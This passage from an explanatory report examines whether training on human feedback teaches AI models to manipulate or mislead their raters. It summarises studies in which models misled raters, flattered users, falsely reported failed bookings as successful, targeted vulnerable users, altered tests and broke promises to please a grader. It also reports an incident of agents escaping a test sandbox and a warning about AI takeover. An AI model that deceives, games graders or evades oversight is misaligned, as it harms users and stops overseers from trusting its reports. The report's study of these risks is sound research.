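The gain doesn't need to be this large. If influencing the person lowers the reward by c in the first step and raises it by g in each later step, it increases the total reward whenever the horizon H is greater than 1 + c/g. When c is 100 and g is 1, that means any horizon longer than 101 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that the AI can't reverse. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, every best policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

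They say an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with how it would develop if the AI did nothing. The comparison with inaction matters because people change anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in people's circumstances among the causes. If we measured influence against Bob's values on the first day, we would wrongly blame the AI for changes like these.

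An influence incentive isn't always bad. The same numbers could describe somebody who hates their first month of exercise and then comes to love it. Whichever state Bob is in, his two reward functions also imply different best actions for the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for deciding whose judgement should count.

The timing of the rating also matters. In the calculation above, Bob rates the first exposure before it has changed him, so the AI initially loses reward by influencing him. If he rated it afterwards, the AI would avoid that loss, and influencing him would increase its reward even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this second case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A persuasive answer might therefore be rated only by people it has already changed.

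### Selection without intention

A system can learn to manipulate people without planning to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has an intent only if some process of reasoning or planning connects the behaviour to an objective. For example, a video recommender could earn more viewing time by steering people into a long series that they feel obliged to finish, without representing that feeling. A system may also have an incentive for a behaviour but never learn it, perhaps because it has too little data or training.

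The basic process resembles natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

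Suppose 10 per cent of the health assistant's answers flatter Anna. Because these answers tend to earn slightly better ratings, one training step multiplies their probability by 1.09 and the probability of the other answers by 0.99. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.09 − 0.1, or 0.009, so the share of flattering answers rises to 10.9 per cent. If flattery keeps the same relative advantage, the share reaches about 93 per cent after fifty steps. The calculation is the same whether flattery caused the better ratings or merely tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons.

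Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed its answer. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. When they had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

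This makes sense because each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right half the time was much better than guessing, while one that was right a quarter of the time was no better. The reward contained no mistakes, but the model still learnt to defer to other people's errors. However, following a hint in an arithmetic question is very different from changing a person's values, and the equation accounts for changes between training steps but doesn't predict future ones.

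### Does the system come to want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and doesn't automatically become something a trained system cares about. Turner therefore objects to how researchers often describe this risk, as if the system were trying to get reward.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the habits the robot has just used. The robot gets better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. Even if it later learns what the button does, its training has not given it a habit of seeking button presses. A robot that cared about clean rooms would have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button more and clean less.

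Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this needn't produce systems whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose main goal is to spread their genes. Selection for reward also favours everything that reliably comes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

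The objection is serious for the mathematical results, which describe the best possible policies. For example, Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that already knows how its actions affect what it will learn. A real system might never try the actions that would let it manipulate its teacher, and training can't strengthen behavior the system never tries. So the theorems don't show that every system trained on ratings will try to control the people who give them.

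On Turner's account, the assistant can still develop harmful habits. If reassuring answers earn good ratings, training strengthens reassurance, whatever the assistant cares about. Training reinforces an effect on the user most easily when the rating soon follows, as when a compliment improves Anna's mood before she taps the thumbs-up. A slow change in her values is harder to reinforce, because training would have to connect an answer in January with a rating in June. That could happen if a developer trained the assistant on how satisfied people were after months of use. The change could also be a side effect, if a habit that earned good ratings in short conversations gradually changed her values.

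Turner limits the argument to training methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Some systems instead search for a high predicted reward each time they act. For example, a recommender might predict how each possible sequence of videos would affect a user's future viewing, then pick the sequence with the highest predicted reward. If its predictions were good enough, it would find ways to influence the user that increase its reward, even if it hadn't developed a habit of doing so.

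There is also newer evidence that language models can learn to act on what they believe a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

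| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader when its preferences differed from those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test.

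*Physics of RL* analyses a simple mathematical model and suggests that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely. Turner had already raised this possibility, reasoning that thinking about reward could help with every task, while a habit such as picking up rubbish helps with only a few.

These results count against any broad claim that training won't make models pursue a grader's approval. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim that reward itself won't become a system's main goal, because Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it for another purpose. The models also followed the grader's supposed preferences without trying to change them. But a model that tracks what its grader will approve of has part of what it would need to deliberately influence a human grader.

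### How influence multiplies the proxy's errors

The danger grows with the system's power over people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system has little incentive to try to change people if it barely affects them, but often has one if it can influence them easily.

A simple calculation shows why the effect can grow quickly. Suppose a system divides its effort between improving its answers, by an amount q, and influencing the rater, by an amount i. Its effort is limited so that q² + i² = 1. Influence has no value to the rater, but it raises the rating by a for each unit:

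rating = q + a × i

The rating is highest when i is a times as large as q.

| Power to influence (a) | True quality (q) | Rating | Amount by which the rating is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 2.85 |

Doubling the power to influence from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the error about four times as large, because each unit of influence raises the rating twice as much and the system puts about twice as much effort into influence. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the most manipulative system was the best. Real systems may not face such a neat trade-off, since a more capable model could become both more helpful and more persuasive.

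Influence can also outlast the conversation. A flaw in a reward model only raises the scores of answers that exploit it, but a change in Anna can affect her rating of every later answer. *REALab* (2020), which describes a way to test whether systems tamper with their feedback, compares two ways to raise ratings. A system could direct a user's attention to raise their average rating, or it could permanently replace the rating mechanism with one that always gives top marks. The permanent change may be harder to achieve, but it is a more attractive target for any search that maximises observed feedback.

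This weakens one of the developer's main repairs, collecting fresh ratings and training a new reward model. If the assistant has already changed Anna's standards, her fresh ratings will reflect the change. If the developer pools ratings from many users, the new reward model will also apply her altered standards to people who have never used the assistant.

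## Have models trained on human feedback learnt to exploit the people who rate them?

To show that a model exploits its raters, researchers need to know how the raters judged its answers and whether the answers were good. Quality is easiest to check when a question has a known right answer, so an early test with human raters used reading comprehension and programming tasks.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

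Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models and paid raters to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters saw the question, the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too many to read in three minutes.

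In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues used slower, more thorough checks to establish what was correct. Several people without a time limit had agreed on the answers for the reading task, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

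The training rewarded the models for what people would probably approve of. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, and this crude reward matched their verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts matched one another.

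| Before and after training | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

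The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for more than 70 per cent of the raters in each reading experiment and for 90 per cent in the programming one, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

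The raters' comments suggest what changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, or it invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After training it still invented evidence, but the evidence sounded relevant and the model defended the same answer throughout. The programs became harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test the rater thought of, but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests.

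Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with correct labels. The reading model now earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted increased much less than before. Raters of the reading answers often said they were unsure, because the new reward didn't encourage convincing explanations. Raters of the programs became more confident, and their confidence became more accurate. This suggests that the damage came mainly from rewarding errors that the raters missed, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Unfortunately, correct labels exist only for tasks like these, and most of the questions people like Anna ask have no answer key.

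The study also tested whether an existing detector, which reads a model's internal activations, could spot flawed programs. The detector had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the model from this experiment.

### Was the training realistic?

How much these results matter depends on whether ordinary training produced them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reading model usually received too little of the passage to answer the question, because the program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument,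 with none of the passage.

A model in that position can learn little about which answers are right, though it can learn to sound convincing. In their rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time and then argued for it.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training as the reward score increased.

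They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original simulation, but their control run makes that doubtful. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. So the change of model or prompt must have mattered too. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, whereas the original complaint was that answers became more convincing without becoming more correct. Accuracy that stays flat could be consistent with that complaint.

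Their rerun covered only one of the three experiments and didn't include human raters. They didn't rerun the experiment in which the error rate reached 58.5 per cent, although its reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

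The original team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long source in a few minutes. The second point seems fair. Anna can't check the medical literature, and a reward model trained on her taps will reward arguments she can't verify. But a health assistant has usually been trained on a good deal of medicine, whereas this model often had no way of finding the right answer. A model that could gain reward by being right would have less incentive to bluff.

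The measurements on people still have some value, because raters who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, however those models were produced. But the critique removes most of the evidence that a competent developer following standard practice would get the same result on the reading task.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern using different measures. It counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a sharp increase. All four kinds also became more common in a test based on a marketplace. This is evidence about what the model wrote, and doesn't show how often a reader would have believed it.

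### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Unlike paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, a user who taps a thumbs-up is judging advice about their own life and may have a stake in hearing that they are right. The obvious way for a model to earn that thumbs-up is sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. Those studies gave some evidence that human feedback contributes to this tendency, but left it unclear how much of it the models had already learnt from the text they were first trained to imitate.

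Williams and colleagues therefore began with a chatbot that mostly behaved well, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model played the users. In each round the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the training made highly rated behaviour more likely. They used four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learnt |
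|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
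| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because their method just sampled the chatbot's ordinary range of answers and reinforced those that got a thumbs-up, with no sophisticated search for manipulative ones. In the political setting, the chatbot was already fairly sycophantic and training made it worse, but in the therapy setting it had started out giving sensible advice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same harmful behaviour.

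When the researchers let the trained chatbot write down its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Some of this reasoning looks like a plan to deceive users for the users' own good. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

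### Harming two users in a hundred

In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful advice, and the rest rewarded good advice. Those who rewarded harmful advice were the vulnerable users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learnt to encourage them in harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages. It also didn't depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it, since other differences between the two groups' backgrounds also produced it.

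If a chatbot can identify vulnerable users, training on user approval favours targeting them with harmful encouragement, however few they are. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns approval from 98 per cent of users, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns it from 2 per cent. Giving each group what it approves of earns approval from everyone. The other users' ratings don't penalise this targeting, because they concern different conversations.

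By the same arithmetic, whether targeting earns more approval than good advice for everyone depends on how well the clues identify vulnerable users. Suppose the chatbot recognises every vulnerable user but also mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary users for vulnerable ones. Targeting then earns approval from about 99 per cent of users, which is still more than good advice for everyone would earn. If it mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary users, approval falls to about 95 per cent, which is less. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the break-even point is an error rate of about 2 per cent. The simulated users had backgrounds written to differ, which made them easier to tell apart than real people would be. But a chatbot with a long memory of someone's conversations might have very good clues.

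### Which remedies worked?

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was getting better.

The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests were not much use. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the kind of user who brings out the behaviour.

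Another approach let a judge veto any conversation, removing it from the training data however much the user had liked it. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well human annotators would do. In different versions, the judge used a general question about harm, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harmfulness. Another version used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

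Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the better ones didn't add up when they were combined. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learnt to be harmful from borderline ones the judge had let through. In the other two settings, the judge often failed to recognise the problem.

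The booking chatbot gave the most worrying result. With a veto in place, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learnt to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never find out that a remark about the weather had covered up a software error. The chatbot still had an incentive to hide failures because users disliked hearing about them.

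### How much can simulated users establish?

The simulations show what this kind of training does when a thumbs-up rewards harmful advice, but not how many real people would give that thumbs-up. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they describe as unrealistic one setting in which users try something risky and then rate the chatbot by how it went. Their best defence is the experiment in which only 2 per cent of users were exploitable. If so few are enough to produce the harmful behaviour, the simulation needn't describe most people correctly. That defence is reasonable, though the arithmetic above suggests that it depends on the chatbot being able to identify those few users.

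They had also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. Critics have since weakened that evidence, including Micah Carroll, a lead author of the simulation study. He and his co-authors still accept that models trained on user feedback have an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. Their doubts concern training on paid annotators' ratings.

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users do the rating, the conversation itself contains clues about them, and personalisation is a legitimate reason for the model to use those clues.

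The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten, because in theory longer horizons should make manipulation more rewarding. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm. Their method may have been too weak, so these experiments leave the prediction about longer horizons untested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

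A similar problem reached real users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by ChatGPT users. OpenAI's existing reward signals covered qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

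Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. Given the good results, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague concerns.

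By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal probably added to the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

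This is the best evidence so far that feedback from ordinary users can push a widely used model towards flattery. But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. The account also doesn't show that the model had learnt to pick out vulnerable people, as the models in the simulations did.

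The trial missed the problem because it asked users whether they liked the answers, which is close to what the new signal was rewarding. A trial like that can't detect when people like something that is bad for them. The testers' unease was based on a different kind of evidence, and it was justified. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and to include tests for sycophancy. Users' reactions did play some part in correcting the problem, since feedback from the wider release was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend.

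### Models that attend to their grader

The chatbots in these studies could have learnt flattery as a habit, without any belief that they were being scored. More recent work has examined whether models also form beliefs about the grader and act on them. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 was far more likely to break a promise when it believed that an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task. Several other results from their study make it less likely that this was an accident of one test.

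They also gave the models beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. In the invented documents, the grader's preference again conflicted with somebody else's. This conflict is essential because a model that learns only what the grader likes might adopt that preference on the assumption that users share it.

Later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader on these matters. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, their preference between the two changed much less during training. So the later models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than simply more impressionable.

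In a second test of honesty, the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator. The pattern was the same as in the broken-promise test: beliefs about the grader affected the late version's choice much more than the early version's.

In the promise test, the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty sharply reduced the rate. A developer with a reliable grader could therefore get honest behaviour, but only for as long as the model thinks the grader rewards it.

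Training that rewards cheating seems to make models adapt more to what they believe about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two models that learnt to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On short programming problems, beliefs about the grader shifted the style of the original gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points and that of the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents about the grader never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learnt something more general than how to alter them.

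Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from two other recent models. Anthropic found that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained.

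None of these graders was a person. The o3 experiments used documents about a program that marks code, mostly on short tasks, and all the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't describe a finished product. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders when it writes code and rely on simpler habits of pleasing people when it chats. Their study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader wants, enough to override a promise, but not that o3 manipulated human raters or tried to change what its grader wanted.

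### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the trend could end very badly. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lecture.

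He stressed that no quantitative model supports a figure for the risk, and that any number is subjective opinion. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect the risk to be something like a coin flip. He hopes the real risk is much lower, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic responses from governments. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three.

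In Wiblin's summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, a model that loses reward for cheating may learn to hide the cheating better, and it may eventually treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

The o3 results support the first part of this argument quite well, at least for automatic graders. The booking chatbot gives some support to the claim about concealment, because it replaced a lie that the judge would catch with a nudge that the judge tended to miss. But a small model can start doing this without any intent to hide something.

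Christiano's main real-world example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the restrictions on their test environment and reached the internet. Fakti reports that there were around 1,200 agents, and that about 700 of them took part in actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's account of the lecture, they were cheating to get a good mark in a security test. This is much more serious than flattering a user, and it involved capable systems working together. Even so, by Wiblin's account, the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome or have any ambition to seize control, as they would in a takeover attempt.

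The part of the argument with the least evidence is that training for high scores would supply those missing pieces. One recent experiment suggests that the damage can stay contained. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The model learnt to cheat readily, but on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the normal version. It also refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

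It did agree to such things when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A chatbot whose users can tap a thumbs-up arguably always has a visible grader, so the boundary might protect Anna less than it first appears to.

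## Can AI systems change what people believe and value, and do they?

Training on approval can teach a model to influence the people who rate it, but the harm depends on how easily people are influenced. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots can shift opinions when instructed to. They know less about the effects of everyday use, and very little about whether chatbots change people's values as well as their opinions.

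### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives effects in points relative to that group.

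| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

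The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

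The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. Participants were also poor at telling when a partner was misleading them, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learnt a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Raters would probably reward false claims in training too.

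It also complicates the distinction Simon (2026) draws in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* between persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. These participants could in principle have inspected the reasons, but few people could check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The stakes were tiny, so the result may not carry over to large donations or votes.

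Other large experiments also found that models persuade well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### How much of the effect lasts?

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

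Earlier studies found a similar decline over a shorter period. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the psychologist David Rand said that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. He added that effects lasting a month are comparatively rare in social science.

A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. If half of the effect faded each month and repeated conversations added up in full, one conversation a month would eventually shift a person's opinion by up to twice as much as a single conversation does. Nobody knows whether the effects add up like this. People might instead lose patience, or might already have heard the best arguments.

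### Eight weeks of covert argument

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closest to testing slow manipulation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

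Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through open persuasion.

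The covert effect may be zero. Assuming three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier views, the margin of error is roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way. The true effect could then be as high as about 0.12, only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's minds by slipping arguments into everyday conversation. It fits Tadepalli's broader observation in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that campaigns and intelligence agencies now have access to superhuman persuaders, yet there is no sign of the effects outside experiments.

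The result is weaker evidence about manipulation that emerges from training. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, which may have been rare, and the experimenters chose its target in advance. Training on ratings would instead reinforce whichever changes in people most easily raised the ratings they gave, which might have nothing to do with economic policy.

### Influence over people who haven't made up their minds

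Covert influence looks much stronger when people ask an AI to help them decide something. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to use its coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. The researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and didn't tell the analysts.

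The analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Analysts who already had a view abandoned it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Seventy-seven per cent of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent acknowledged doing so. Fifty-two per cent considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, although the agent had swayed them about as much as it swayed the others.

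The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, and when it opposed expansion, 36 per cent did. By then the analysts had results and a threshold for success. The researchers had made the agents' leanings unusually strong in order to measure their influence, so everyday effects may be smaller.

In another example, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) had 2,012 people shop for an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. The chatbots' promotion of sponsored titles had a large effect on what people chose.

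These results don't necessarily conflict with the eight-week experiment. Its participants already had an opinion on the policy and weren't asking the chatbot to settle it. The analysts and the book buyers wanted help making a choice, and many probably had no firm preference. Anna's question about her tablets is closer to their situation, so an assistant could have a good deal of influence over what she does about her blood pressure even if it can't change her politics.

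### From opinions to moral judgements

Someone can change their opinion of a policy because they learn a new fact, without changing what they care about. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure values more directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, with an average age of 23, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly.

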